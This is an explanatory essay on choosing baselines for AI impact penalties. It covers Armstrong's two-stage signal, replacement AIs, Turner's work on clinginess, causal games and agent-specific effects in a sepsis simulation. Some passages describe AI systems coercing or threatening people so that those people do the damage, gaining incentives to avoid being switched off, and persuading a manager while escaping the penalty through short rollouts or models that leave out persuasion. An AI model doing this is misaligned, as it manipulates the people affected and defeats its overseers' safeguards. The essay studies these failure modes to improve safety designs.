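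A small calculation shows how serious the doubt could be. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a blocked signal at 0.0001. They also allow a chance of 0.001 that they have misunderstood the device, in which case it fails half the time. Then the signal fails. The probability that they had misunderstood the device is now

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.83$$

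So sensible engineers would mostly conclude that their model was wrong. They might halt other projects, suspect sabotage or call in outside investigators. The baseline would then be a world in some turmoil, which is a poor standard for judging whether the AI has disturbed anything.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Armstrong's 2015 post. In his example, a button sets off explosives with a probability of 99.9999%, and an AI plans for the case where they don't go off. When such a button fails, he wrote, people probably panic and turn off the machine anyway. The AI may also form strange beliefs when it reasons from something so improbable. Christiano advised conditioning on events that are reasonably likely.

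The second worry, that people try again, undermines the penalty more directly. Suppose the signal fails on Monday and the staff succeed on Tuesday. The idle world then contains the same AI, started a day later. If the AI would take over the world, it would do so in both cases, and most of the coarse facts the penalty compares would soon be the same.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting a method from Armstrong's post *Acausal trade barriers* to this problem. The method subtracts from an AI's utility the amount it would expect if it had never been turned on. In the post's example, two AIs that never meet can each make either ten of the item the other wants or one of the item it wants itself. Normally both do better by cooperating. After the subtraction, an AI gets no credit for the ten items its partner would have made without it, so it makes its own single item instead.

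Armstrong and Levinstein don't give the details of the adaptation, and they aren't obvious. The subtraction uses the $\neg X$ world as it is, including any second attempt to start the AI. The AI therefore gets no credit for what a restarted copy would achieve, but the copy is still in the baseline.

### The two-stage signal

In March 2015 Armstrong proposed a way to keep people calm if the AI doesn't start. The signal that starts the AI passes through two stages. The first stage blocks it 1% of the time, and the second blocks it with a probability of only 0.0001. People see only whether the AI starts, so they can't tell which stage blocked the signal. The AI's baseline is the world in which the second stage blocked it.

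The chance that the first stage blocks the signal is 0.01. The chance that it gets through the first stage and fails at the second is $0.99 \times 0.0001 = 0.000099$. People who see that the AI hasn't started therefore blame the first stage with probability

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.000099} \approx 0.99$$

When the second stage fails, people react as they would to a first-stage failure, which everybody knew had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening. The engineers from the earlier calculation would now see about a 5% chance that they had misunderstood the device, instead of 83%.

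The arithmetic doesn't stop people from trying again, so Armstrong relies on them to prepare for the failure. People will think seriously about a failure that happens one time in a hundred, and they may take out insurance or commit in advance not to retry. But someone who bought an AI to do a job still wants the job done, and retrying is more natural when the fault is familiar. If the commitment holds, the baseline becomes a world where people have agreed to go without the AI and made arrangements for it, which most owners of a broken machine haven't done.

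The second stage also seems unnecessary for an impact penalty. Since the probabilities given $\neg X$ don't depend on how likely $\neg X$ is, with a single stage that fails 1% of the time, people would react just as calmly and the baseline would be the same. The owners would have almost exactly as many failed starts as with two stages. This is close to Christiano's advice to use likely events. The second stage may matter more for Armstrong's other proposals, in which the AI's goals depend on the rare event.

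Anyone who can read the logs, test the wire or time the failure can learn which stage blocked the signal. That may be manageable for one machine in one laboratory, but it is harder to manage for a service with many users. At a million starts a day, the first stage would block about 10,000 and the second about 99, so the operator's engineers would have many cases to study.

The meaning of $\neg X$ also changes. If a single start fails, the AI is still available to everyone else, and the user can reload the page or ask a colleague whose copy is working. The idle world would be a world without the service only if one signal turned it on for all users at once. A failure of that signal would be in the news, and few companies would accept a 1% chance of it.

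Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest controlling what people know by sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is active. Any visible difference between $X$ and $\neg X$ then comes from the AI's decisions rather than its existence. This works only until somebody receives a message from the box. News that the AI did anything at all could affect later AI development, economic policy or even philosophy. In that case, no scale factor would allow a small, safe effect, and the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact.

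Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to put a substitute in the box that would send a message if the AI were off. It could be a chatbot, a selection of random internet messages, or a human who has sworn to keep quiet about it. The substitute works like a placebo in a drug trial. The clinic could have a clerk who places orders under the AI's name whenever the AI is off, and the nurse would then behave the same whether or not the AI was on. The penalty now pushes the AI toward imitating the clerk, so they would exempt a specified sign of success from the comparison, such as an announcement a year later that the advice was good.

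Armstrong's 2012 post also makes a more modest suggestion for the same problem, which is to run a very large number of different experiments. People would react strongly to the first low-impact AIs but much less once such AIs were common, so the reaction to any single experiment might be small.

### The replacement AI

Turner made a different objection in a forum discussion about baselines. He thought that if an AI did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design doesn't work and try another variant. He wrote that people usually imagine everyone going about their lives without another thought for advanced AI, which he considered unlikely.

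The effect on the penalty is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let $x$ be the number of patients served after the AI's order and $b$ the number served if the clinic goes without an AI. If the AI does nothing, there is a probability $q$ that the clinic installs a replacement, which places the same order. The average baseline is $qx + (1-q)b$, so the penalty is

$$\big|x - qx - (1-q)b\big| = (1-q)\,|x - b|$$

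With $q = 0.9$, every penalty shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the penalty for the careless order in the first row of the table falls from 35 to 3.5. The ranking of the two orders stays the same, so a designer who knows $q$ could correct this error by raising $\beta$ tenfold, unlike the mistake about the inert nurse. If a replacement is certain, no value of $\beta$ helps. This is the same situation as the backup AI in the previous section, except that nobody installed the backup beforehand, and people bring it in because the first AI disappointed them.

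The problem is harder if the replacement also has an impact penalty. To decide what to do, the replacement must predict what would happen if it did nothing. In that case, people would adjust and restart it, and the next version would have to make the same prediction. Turner asked where this would end, and guessed that people would eventually try a completely different kind of agent.

If the chain never ends, the calculation doesn't determine any behaviour. Suppose every AI in the chain expects its successor to do exactly what it does. Then neither a careful order nor a careless one is penalised, because the next AI would have placed the same order. If the chain does end with a different kind of agent, the baseline includes whatever that agent does. After several cautious AIs that did nothing, people might well choose one with no impact penalty, and the first AI could then do a lot of damage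 before the outcome was worse than its baseline.

The objection is strongest when the AI is on and silent, because people have reason to blame its design. Armstrong's signal avoids much of this problem because people who blame the wire have no reason to redesign the AI, though they are more likely to simply restart it.

Turner thought that a stepwise baseline doesn't fail in this way. That seems right for a single skipped action, since people wouldn't scrap an AI for pausing briefly. But in an inaction rollout the AI stops for good, and people in the simulation would notice and replace it. They would do this in both of the rollouts that the penalty compares, so most of their reaction cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the replacement carries out the skipped action, because that action then looks as if it would have happened anyway.

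### Comatose drivers and empty roads

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used traffic to show how strange stepwise idleness can be when applied to people, in a discussion of what we mean when we say that others have an impact on us. If the baseline is that every other driver does nothing from this moment on, the other drivers are all comatose, and there are many accidents and a huge traffic jam. By that standard, other drivers have a huge impact on you all the time, just by continuing to drive.

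Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline has problems. She thought inaction was still the natural comparison, but that it should start earlier, so that the other driver never leaves the garage rather than falling asleep at the wheel. Shah replied that an episode in reinforcement learning has an obvious beginning, but it's unclear when a person's inaction should start. Also, if no other driver ever leaves the garage, the roads are always empty, and you feel an impact from not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour, which seems wrong too.

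The two versions also differ in what bystanders can see. People around a comatose driver brake, swerve and call an ambulance. Nobody notices a car that stayed in its garage, except perhaps a passenger who was waiting for it. In an example from Krakovna's 2020 post, a car has accelerated toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing, and by default it keeps its speed. As with the open door, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo what it has started, and the agent would probably even be penalized for stopping. The initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to stop. Both baselines require a forecast of the pedestrian's behaviour. A real pedestrian steps onto the crossing because they expect a driver to brake, and might jump back on seeing that the car isn't slowing down.

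Shah's own proposal compares what an agent does with what the affected person expected it to do. Under this baseline, normal driving has almost no impact, while falling into a coma and causing an accident has a large one. For everyday harms, it gives the same answer as stepwise inaction, since nobody expects a stranger to step on their feet or steal their wallet.

In the clinic, the staff expect a careful order, so the baseline is 100 patients. The penalty is 0 for the careful order and 50 for the careless one, which is the ranking the designer wanted. But the AI can now be penalized for doing nothing. If the nurse trusts the silent AI ($p = 0.2$), the clinic serves 50 patients and the penalty is 50, the same as for the careless order.

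That could be a problem for shutdown. Turner, commenting on Vika's post, warned that a baseline comparing each step with the current state gives an agent strong reasons to avoid being switched off, because it is on now and could stay on. Shah had said his proposal came from the same sort of reasoning as a previous-state baseline. People who decide to switch an AI off expect it to stop, but other users may not, so it matters whose expectations count. An AI could also lower its penalty by teaching people to expect careless orders.

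Krakovna pointed out that a baseline based on people's expectations still needs a counterfactual, since someone has to model how the world would have unfolded as expected. It also requires a lot of subjective information from people, and a person may not have one definite expectation. Someone can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and also feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah largely agreed. He saw no clear way to write his baseline in code, and had offered it as an account of what people call impact, not as a way to prevent catastrophes. He suggested that there may be no natural baseline.

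One compromise between inaction and expectation is to compare the AI with a less capable version of itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests replacing the null action with a policy that is known to be safe but isn't very good. In his comments on the 2020 post, Turner similarly suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using it as the stepwise baseline. A driver following such a policy would stay in lane and stop at red lights.

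In the clinic, the dull policy might repeat last month's order. This makes it much easier to predict what people would do, because the nurse sees deliveries arriving as usual and has nothing to react to. But the dull policy's own effects become part of the baseline. If repeating last month's order leaves 20 patients without medicine every month, the AI can do the same without a penalty.

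## Should other people's actions be held fixed or allowed to change?

Even after a designer has defined what it means for the AI to be idle, the baseline depends on how much of people's actual behaviour the designer assumes would stay the same. Suppose an AI orders a household's groceries. A week's food arrives every Sunday night, and nobody in the household has been to a shop for months. The designer wants to know how many days the household would have gone without food if the AI had stayed idle for one week.

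One way to answer is to replay the household's recorded actions in the idle world. During the actual week, people opened the fridge, cooked, and never went to a shop. If they did the same in the idle world, they would open an empty fridge every day for a week and still not go shopping.

Another way is to hold the household's policy fixed, meaning its habits. In this household, somebody goes shopping on the evening of the third day that the fridge is empty. This rule never applied in the actual week, but in the idle world it applies on day 3, so the household goes 3 days without food.

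The designer can also let the household re-plan, meaning that it chooses new habits knowing the service has ended. It then shops on Sunday and never runs out.

A full delivery leaves no days without food. If the deviation measure is the absolute difference in days without food, the full delivery's measured impact is 7, 3 or 0. The table also includes a short delivery, which runs out after five days and leaves the household without food for two days.

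| Assumption about the household | Days without food if the AI is idle | Penalty, full delivery | Penalty, short delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Habits | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Re-planning | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The short delivery has the larger penalty only under re-planning. Counting only losses doesn't help in the other two rows, because the short delivery would then have no penalty, just as the clinic's careless order had none when the designer assumed an inert nurse.

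### Why Turner made the human act as if the plan had happened

Alex Turner worked through this choice in a 2018 forum post, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. Turner calls an agent clingy if it avoids having effects itself and also stops other people from having them. His example is a small forest fire. An agent might light it, persuade someone to light it, unintentionally provoke someone into lighting it, or start a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. In every case the fire happens only if the agent acts. An agent penalized for all of these has a reason to control everyone who might react to it.

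Turner models a game in which a human, $H$, and a machine, $M$, each choose an action every turn. He assumes that $M$ can identify all the relevant agents and perfectly predict their actions, and at first he also assumes that side effects form a list of separate events. Let $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$ be the policies of $H$ and $M$, and let $\pi_M^{:t}$ mean that $M$ follows $\pi_M$ for $t$ steps and then does nothing, so that under $\pi_M^{:0}$ it never acts. Then $\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ is the list of everything that happens, immediately or later, as a result of the two policies.

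In the one-off case, $M$ makes a single choice. It faces two buttons, one of which razes a city for a gain of 0.001 utility while the other does nothing. The penalty covers

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M^{:0})$$

where the minus sign removes everything that would also have happened with an idle machine. This works because $H$ has no later turn in which to respond.

In the stationary case, $M$ chooses repeatedly, but earlier actions never change which actions are available later or what they do. $H$ can now watch $M$ and react. Suppose $M$ presses a button and $H$, seeing this, presses another. In the idle world $H$ sees nothing and presses nothing, so the formula above attributes $H$'s button to $M$. Turner's objection is that this ignores $H$'s right to change its mind. He therefore has $H$ act, in the idle world, as if it had watched $M$ carry out the plan,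 while $M$ really does nothing:

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M, \pi_M^{:0})$$

Here $\pi_H|\pi_M$ stands for the actions that $H$ would choose after observing $\pi_M$. $H$'s button now appears on both lists and cancels.

This is the replay assumption, and the household example shows why someone might want it. Suppose the family uses its free Saturdays to paint the kitchen. If the baseline keeps the family's usual habits, nobody paints in the idle world, so the AI is penalized for the painted kitchen and has a reason to stop the family from painting. Under replay, the family paints in both worlds and the AI isn't penalized. But under replay, the family also leaves the fridge empty for a week in the idle world. Replay seems better as a rule for assigning responsibility than as a forecast.

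### The vase that only a push makes breakable

Replay fails even as a rule about responsibility once actions can change what is possible later, which is Turner's third and most realistic case. $M$ pushes a vase to the left, and $H$ then decides to break it, which $H$ can do only because $M$ moved it. In the replayed idle world, $H$ makes the same movements but the vase isn't there, so it survives, and $M$ is penalized for $H$'s decision.

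Turner's remedy is to work through the plan one step at a time. For each step $t$, $M$ simulates one future in which it stops after that step and another in which it stops just before, and it pays for effects that occur only in the longer version. $H$'s choices drop out if $H$ responds to the same observations in both futures. One way to write that is

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M^{:t-1}, \pi_M^{:t}) - \text{effects}(\pi_H|\pi_M^{:t-1}, \pi_M^{:t-1})$$

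When $M$ pushes the vase, $H$ behaves in both futures as if the push had not happened, so nobody breaks anything and $M$ is penalized only for moving the vase. At the next step, both futures include the push, so $H$ breaks the vase in both and the breakage adds nothing to the penalty.

This method can still count effects that never happen. If $M$ knocks a vase off a table and catches it, stopping the plan after the knock results in a broken vase, even though the vase never breaks under the full plan. Turner therefore counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same moment, when $M$ carries out the whole plan. Each of $M$'s own effects then counts exactly once. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps but not with the number of people.

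Both simulations run indefinitely, so they catch delayed effects just as inaction rollouts do. Because the match must be exact, $M$ also can't use harm that would have happened anyway, such as an imminent asteroid strike, as cover for destruction it causes, unless it destroys the same objects in the same way at the same moment.

### Controlling people or acting through them

Turner thought that this solved clinginess, but at a price. Since $M$ pays nothing for what $H$ does, $M$ can get $H$ to do the damage. It could threaten $H$ with something terrible, or coerce $H$ more directly if it has physical access. In Turner's view this wasn't a mistake in the formula. An impact measure that attributes people's reactions to the agent encourages it to take away their freedom to react, and a measure that excuses the agent from those reactions assumes that people are incorruptible. (How an AI might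 exploit people it has influenced is the subject of the next section.)

The main question is whether anyone can distinguish, without making a value judgment, a case where $M$ forces $H$ at gunpoint to break a vase from one where $M$ does something and $H$ decides to break a vase for its own reasons. Turner suspected that any better solution would either give the agents different information at each step or use something like the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that gives each participant the average of what they add over all the orders in which participants could join.

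In the vase example, the Shapley value assigns the whole effect to whichever of $M$ and $H$ joins second, since the first adds nothing alone. Averaged over the two orders, each is responsible for half of the effect. The trade-off remains, because an AI penalized for half of what people do in response to it still has some reason to stop them, and any damage it can arrange for them to do counts only half against it.

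A commenter on the post doubted that the dilemma was so stark. Putting people in stasis is a very large effect, the commenter argued, and an agent that is penalized for people's reactions might simply avoid influencing them unduly, which seemed good. The commenter instead saw a trade-off between offsetting and manipulation. Comparing step by step probably prevents offsetting but encourages manipulation, while comparing with an agent that never acted does the reverse. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.

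He also suggested penalizing any departure from the sequence of changes that would have occurred with an idle agent, with no exemption for anyone's actions. The commenter returned to the asteroid example. If the agent deflects the asteroid, everything people do afterwards departs from a default in which there are no people, so the agent has an incentive to offset its own rescue. This seems decisive against the strictest version, and it is also a reason for caution about using people's idle-world behaviour as the baseline when the AI has improved their situation.

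The post offers thought experiments but no tests, and it assumes an all-knowing agent. The trade-off probably also applies to less capable agents, because it comes from the choice of whose actions to count rather than from prediction errors.

### Do people learn of the change before they choose?

The post deals with how people react to what the AI does. The difference between the household that keeps its habits and the one that re-plans is instead whether people know that the AI has gone when they decide how to behave. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this distinction.

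Their tool is the causal game, a diagram in which arrows connect chance events, decisions and payoffs according to what causes what. Each variable has a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that sets it. For a decision, that rule is the person's policy. An intervention, such as forcing the AI to stop, can enter the diagram at two levels. In a post-policy intervention, everyone has already chosen a policy and doesn't revise it. In a pre-policy intervention, people learn of the change before choosing, so their policies can respond to it. The two differ in what people know when they choose, not in the order of events.

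An intervention on the AI is post-policy for the household if the household keeps its habits, and pre-policy if it re-plans. Replay also fixes the household's actions, even if its policy would have led to different ones.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard example from economics. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. The worker can choose to go to university, which lowers their payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. Getting a job raises it by 5. A firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Its automated hiring system can detect whether the worker has a degree but not whether they are lazy.

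Suppose someone forces every worker to go to university without the firm knowing, so the firm's hiring rule stays the same. If the firm had expected no graduates, its rule for graduates could have been anything, including rejecting them all. The worker's expected payoff could then be as low as $-\frac{3}{2}$, because the worker bears the average cost of university and gets no job. If the rule was to hire graduates, the expected payoff is $\frac{7}{2}$.

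Now suppose that a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows about it. A degree no longer carries any information about the worker, so the firm's best policy is to hire everybody, and the worker's expected payoff is $\frac{17}{4}$. If the firm didn't know about the lottery, the expected payoff could be anywhere from $\frac{7}{4}$ to $\frac{17}{4}$, depending on the hiring rule the firm already had. Whether the firm knows can therefore change the forecast by up to 2.5, in a game where the job itself is worth 5.

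In most real cases, some people know about a change and others don't. Hammond and colleagues' framework treats each intervention as visible either to everyone or to no one. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to agents who each see a different subset of the changes. It also shows that any change to a causal game can be built from four operations: fixing a variable, fixing the rule behind a variable, adding a variable and removing one.

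Suppose the household consists of two adults, Ana and Ben, and the grocery company emails Ana, the account holder, to say the service is ending. If Ana is at home, she re-plans, and nobody goes hungry. If she is away for the week and doesn't mention the email, Ben follows the habit and goes 3 days without food. A model of the idle world would need to include the email as a variable, with an arrow to Ana's policy but not to Ben's.

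### When re-planning has several answers

Re-planning seems the most realistic assumption for people who know what has happened, but it may not give a definite baseline. In the job-market game, Hammond and colleagues assume that the worker and the firm each respond as well as possible to the other, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. There are three kinds:

- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. The worker expects 5.
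- Lazy workers stay away, half of the hard-working ones go, and the firm hires every graduate and four fifths of the rest. The worker expects 4.
- Everybody goes, and the firm hires graduates but at most three fifths of anyone without a degree. The worker expects $\frac{7}{2}$.

The payoffs are the same in all three cases and nobody is making a mistake, so the theory of rational choice doesn't determine which one will happen.

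The same problem comes up in the household when both adults learn that the service has ended. Suppose one of them has to shop each day for them to have food, and a day with food is worth 4 to each of them, minus 2 for whoever makes the trip. In one equilibrium Ana does all the shopping, and in another Ben does. Either way, they never run out of food. In a third equilibrium, each of them shops with probability $\frac{1}{2}$. Shopping is then worth $4 - 2 = 2$ and staying at home is worth $\frac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2$, so neither has a reason to change. Nobody shops on a quarter of all days, which leaves them without food 1.75 days a week on average.

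The re-planned baseline is therefore either 0 or 1.75. If it is 0, the penalty is 0 for the full delivery and 2 for the short one. If it is 1.75, the penalties are 1.75 and 0.25, so the careless, short delivery again gets a lower penalty than the careful, full one.

Hammond and colleagues answer such a question with a set that has one entry for each equilibrium. One can then ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, report the highest and lowest values, or put a probability on each policy. An impact penalty has to be a single number, so its designer must choose one of these approaches, and nothing in the game favors any of them.

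Past behaviour may help. If Ana did all the shopping before the AI arrived, a natural guess is that she would do it again. Hammond and colleagues discuss two principles for using such evidence. Under the simplicity principle, we work out every policy afresh after the intervention, without using what people did in the actual world. Under the closest possible world principle, we keep the policies that the intervention cannot affect and work out only the others again. Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle in most of the paper because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work, and they give a procedure for the other in an appendix.

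The closest-world principle would not settle the matter here. It keeps the supermarket's opening hours fixed, because they don't depend on one household, but the end of the service affects both adults' decisions, so those can change. To use the fact that Ana once did the shopping, a designer would have to assume something about this particular couple beyond their being rational. The framework allows this. Hammond and colleagues describe each person's choices with a rationality relation, which lists the policies the person might choose in given circumstances and can include satisfactory policies as well as the best ones. But adding policies to the list also widens the set of possible baselines.

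### Measuring the part that goes through other people

A designer who cannot decide whether to count people's reactions might still want to know how large they are. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a quantity that measures this. In its main example, an AI recommends a treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician may override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, and a simulation shows that the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended treatment E. E could be the better treatment, or recommending it could have prompted the clinician to step in and do something else.

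To separate these, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three worlds. In the alternative world, the AI takes the alternative action and everyone responds as they naturally would. In the reference world, the AI takes the reference action, again with natural responses. The mixed world starts with the reference action, but the people of interest do what they would have done in the alternative world, while all other agents do what they would have done in the reference world. The agent-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the mixed world and the reference world. In symbols, for an action $a$, a reference action $a^*$, an outcome $y$ and a set $N$ of agents of interest,

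$$\text{ASE}^{N}_{a,a^*}(y) = P(y_{a^*})_{\mathcal{M}^{do(I)}} - P(y_{a^*})_{\mathcal{M}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the causal model, and $y_{a^*}$ means that $y$ occurs when the AI takes $a^*$. The substitutions $do(I)$ create the mixed world by giving every later action by someone in $N$ the value it would have under $a$, and every later action by anyone else the value it would have under $a^*$. A counterfactual version does the same for one particular recorded history.

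The household example illustrates this, using days without food instead of probabilities. The alternative action is the delivery, and the reference action is the no-op.

| World | Delivery? | Household's actions | Days without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | yes | doesn't shop | 0 |
| Reference | no | shops on day 3 | 3 |
| Mixed | no | doesn't shop | 7 |

The reference world is the idle world in which the household keeps its habits, and the mixed world is the one in which it replays its actions. The effect through the household is $7 - 3 = 4$. Because the AI delivers, the household doesn't shop, and that response on its own would leave it without food for four more days. The delivery's total effect is $0 - 3 = -3$, so the AI still helps, but the replay figure of 7 includes making up for a dependence that the AI created.

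*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) calculates the total effect by starting with the agent-specific effect and subtracting the effect of the reverse change, from delivery to no delivery, with everyone held to what they do in the delivery world. Here the reverse change has an effect of $7 - 0 = 7$, so the total is $4 - 7 = -3$. Adding the agent-specific effect to the effect of the delivery with the household's idle-world behaviour held fixed does not give this total. The effect with behaviour held fixed is also $-3$, since a household with food in the fridge and a shopping trip on day 3 never goes hungry, and $4 + (-3) = 1$.

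Earlier work on causality has a related idea, the path-specific effect, which measures how much of an effect passes along chosen arrows of a causal diagram. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain why it gives the wrong answer here. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical condition. The AI's choice of treatment still affects the clinician by changing how ill the patient becomes. But the natural path-specific measure cuts the link from the treatment to the patient's condition, so it is always zero. If that link is restored, the measure can be positive for a clinician who never overrides anything. Both problems arise because path-specific effects compare only two worlds.

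### What has to be true of the noise

Nobody can observe the mixed world, because it combines the AI's behaviour in one world with the people's behaviour in another. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, in general, neither observational data nor experiments on the system can determine the agent-specific effect. Two models can make the same predictions about everything anyone could record and different predictions about the mixed world.

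They get around this with an assumption called noise monotonicity. Each variable in their model depends on its causes and on a random number, the noise. The assumption is that the possible values of the variable have an order, and that a higher random number never leads to a lower value, whatever the causes are:

$$u_1 < u_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(pa, u_1) \le f(pa, u_2)$$

where $pa$ stands for the values of the causes and $f$ for the function that produces the variable. In the household, the noise might be how energetic someone feels on a given day. Under the assumption, feeling more energetic never makes that person less likely to shop, however full the fridge is.

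For example, suppose somebody in the household shops on 30% of days when the fridge is half full and on 80% of days when it is empty. If they shopped on a day when the fridge was half full, then under noise monotonicity they would certainly have shopped if it had been empty. That day must have been among the 30% on which they were most inclined to shop, and all of those are among the 80% on which they would shop with an empty fridge. Without the assumption, these rates allow any probability from one third to 1.

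Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that a model with this property can reproduce any pattern of observed behaviour, for any order of the values. The method is therefore widely usable, but observed behaviour can never show that the assumption is wrong. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the order, which is natural for "shops" and "doesn't shop" but less clear for eight different medical treatments.

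They tested this in a small simulation with a known causal model, in which six agents move across a network and try to spread out evenly. They compared estimates with the true values for 854 alternative actions. Small errors in the assumed policies (up to 0.05 in the probability of a random move) made the estimates only slightly worse. Assuming the wrong order could make them much worse, although assuming the exact reverse of the right order had a relatively small effect.

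### The sepsis experiment

In the main experiment, an AI and a clinician treat a simulated patient for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation, and the clinician accepts the recommendation or replaces it. Both try to keep the patient alive or get them discharged early. Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities, which overstated the effect of antibiotics and understated the effect of blood pressure drugs, so that the clinician would have something to correct. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 set how often the clinician accepted the AI's choice.

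For each level of trust, they generated 100 histories in which the treatment failed. They then kept every alternative action by either party that would have prevented the failure with a probability of at least 0.8, which left 9,197 actions. For each action, they used 100 simulated histories to estimate the part of its effect that went through the other party.

Even with trust at 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's selected actions had an effect through the clinician of more than 0.75. In those cases, the patient would probably have lived if the AI had kept its bad recommendations but the clinician had acted as they would have under the better one. The effect shrank as trust rose and was zero at full trust, as it should be when the clinician never intervenes. The path-specific measure stayed positive at full trust. The pattern was similar for five other randomly chosen sets of orders, which is reassuring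 because the simulator's true causal model is unknown.

The result suggests that a large share of an AI's effect can run through the people who supervise it, which a baseline that replays their actions would ignore. But the simulated clinician is a program trained with a standard planning algorithm, and it is equally likely to override the AI whatever the patient's condition. Real clinicians are presumably more likely to step in when something looks wrong. The experiment also covered only actions that would have reversed a failure, so the 40% is not an estimate for ordinary recommendations.

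The definition of the effect also assumes that people keep their habits. The clinician acts differently in the three worlds because the patient's condition and the AI's recommendations differ, but the trust parameter stays fixed. If the hospital announced that it was withdrawing the AI, clinicians might care for patients quite differently, and none of the three worlds represents that change.

### When each assumption is right

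The right assumption depends mainly on how much time passes, whether people know, and how hard it is for them to adapt.

Replay is accurate when people have no chance to respond. In the second after a robot lets go of its end of a heavy box, replay, habits and re-planning all give the same forecast for the person at the other end. Replay also agrees with habits while nobody can see a difference between the two worlds. On Sunday night, before anyone opens the fridge, a household that got no delivery behaves the same as one that did. A plain stepwise baseline, which looks only one step ahead, can therefore often use replay safely if the steps are short.

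It is right to assume people keep their habits when they can see the consequences of the AI's idleness but either don't know the cause or expect it to pass. This probably describes the first days after an AI goes silent. The assumption can also be right for people who know everything. Suppose that organising a new shopping routine is as bad for the household as 5 days without food. If the AI misses one week, keeping the habit means 3 days without food, so re-planning isn't worth the trouble, and the 0 in the opening example is too optimistic. If it misses two weeks, keeping the habit means 6 days without food, so re-planning is better.

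It is right to assume that people re-plan when they know the change is lasting, have enough time to adapt and would find it worth the trouble. Re-planning is also the natural assumption if "idle" means that nobody ever built the AI, because the household would then have had its own routine all along.

The predictions under these assumptions differ more as the forecast gets longer. The next table extends the example to eight weeks without deliveries, assuming that what the household buys on an emergency trip to the shop lasts until the following Sunday and that the household re-plans whenever it learns that the service has ended.

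| Assumption | Days without food, one week | Days without food, eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 7 | 56 |
| Habits | 3 | 24 |
| Re-planning, household learns at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Re-planning, household learns after a week | 3 | 3 |

Replay is useless as a forecast here, because nobody goes 56 days without buying food just because a delivery service has stopped. The habits row isn't much more believable, since it assumes people find an empty fridge every week for two months without realizing that deliveries have stopped. These errors matter most for initial inaction baselines and inaction rollouts, which need long forecasts.

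The last row seems the most plausible for an AI that stops without notice. To calculate it, a designer has to model people as following their habits for the first week and re-planning afterwards, and has to estimate when they will notice. If the household takes three weeks to notice that the service has ended, the figure rises from 3 to 9.

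## Can an AI escape the penalty by acting through people it has influenced?

An AI can change what people do just by doing its job, as when the household with the grocery deliveries stopped shopping. It can also change what people do by talking to them. If one of those people then causes damage, the penalty may count the damage as that person's doing, or as something that would have happened anyway.

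An invented case shows when an AI can escape the penalty by influencing people. In 30 days, a manager will decide whether to cancel a service that 100 people use. Without the messages described here, the manager would keep it. The manager's AI assistant can't cancel the service itself, but on each of the first five days it sends the manager a message about how much the service costs. Each message raises the chance of cancellation by 0.1, so after five messages the chance is 0.5. The deviation measure is the absolute difference in the expected number of people who have the service.

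With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the designer simulates two futures for each message. In one the AI sends the message and then falls silent, and in the other it falls silent straight away. If the model of the manager is accurate, the two futures differ by 0.1 in the chance of cancellation, which is 10 people. Each message therefore costs 10, and all five cost 50. The AI can't save anything by spreading the persuasion more thinly. Let $c_k$ be the chance that the manager cancels after $k$ messages followed by silence. The total is

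$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} 100\,|c_k - c_{k-1}| \;\ge\; 100\,|c_5 - c_0|$$

because the silent future after one message is also the baseline for the next. If the manager ignores four messages and gives way at the fifth, the fifth carries the whole charge.

The penalty disappears if the model leaves out persuasion. In a simulation where the manager ignores messages, the service survives in both futures, so no message is penalized. The penalty also disappears if the simulation is too short to reach the decision. A seven-day rollout that starts on day 5 ends on day 12, well before the manager decides. When later rollouts do reach the decision, the manager already leans toward cancelling in both futures, so the baseline includes the likely cancellation.

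An AI that planned with a model that leaves out persuasion would see no point in persuading anybody. But an agent that learns by trial and error, as Krakovna and colleagues' agents did, can discover without any model of the manager that certain messages lead to reward. Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 80 if the service ends, because that frees up money, and the scale factor $\beta$ is 1. Each message then adds 8 to its expected reward, so sending one is worthwhile if the penalty is 0 but not if it is 10.

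The initial inaction baseline compares what the manager does with what the manager would have done if the assistant had never written. The designer doesn't have to simulate the effect of any message, because the cancellation can be observed. If the model correctly predicts that the manager would have kept the service, the penalty on the day after the decision is 100 if the service ends and 0 if it continues. The expected penalty for five messages is then 50, the same as before.

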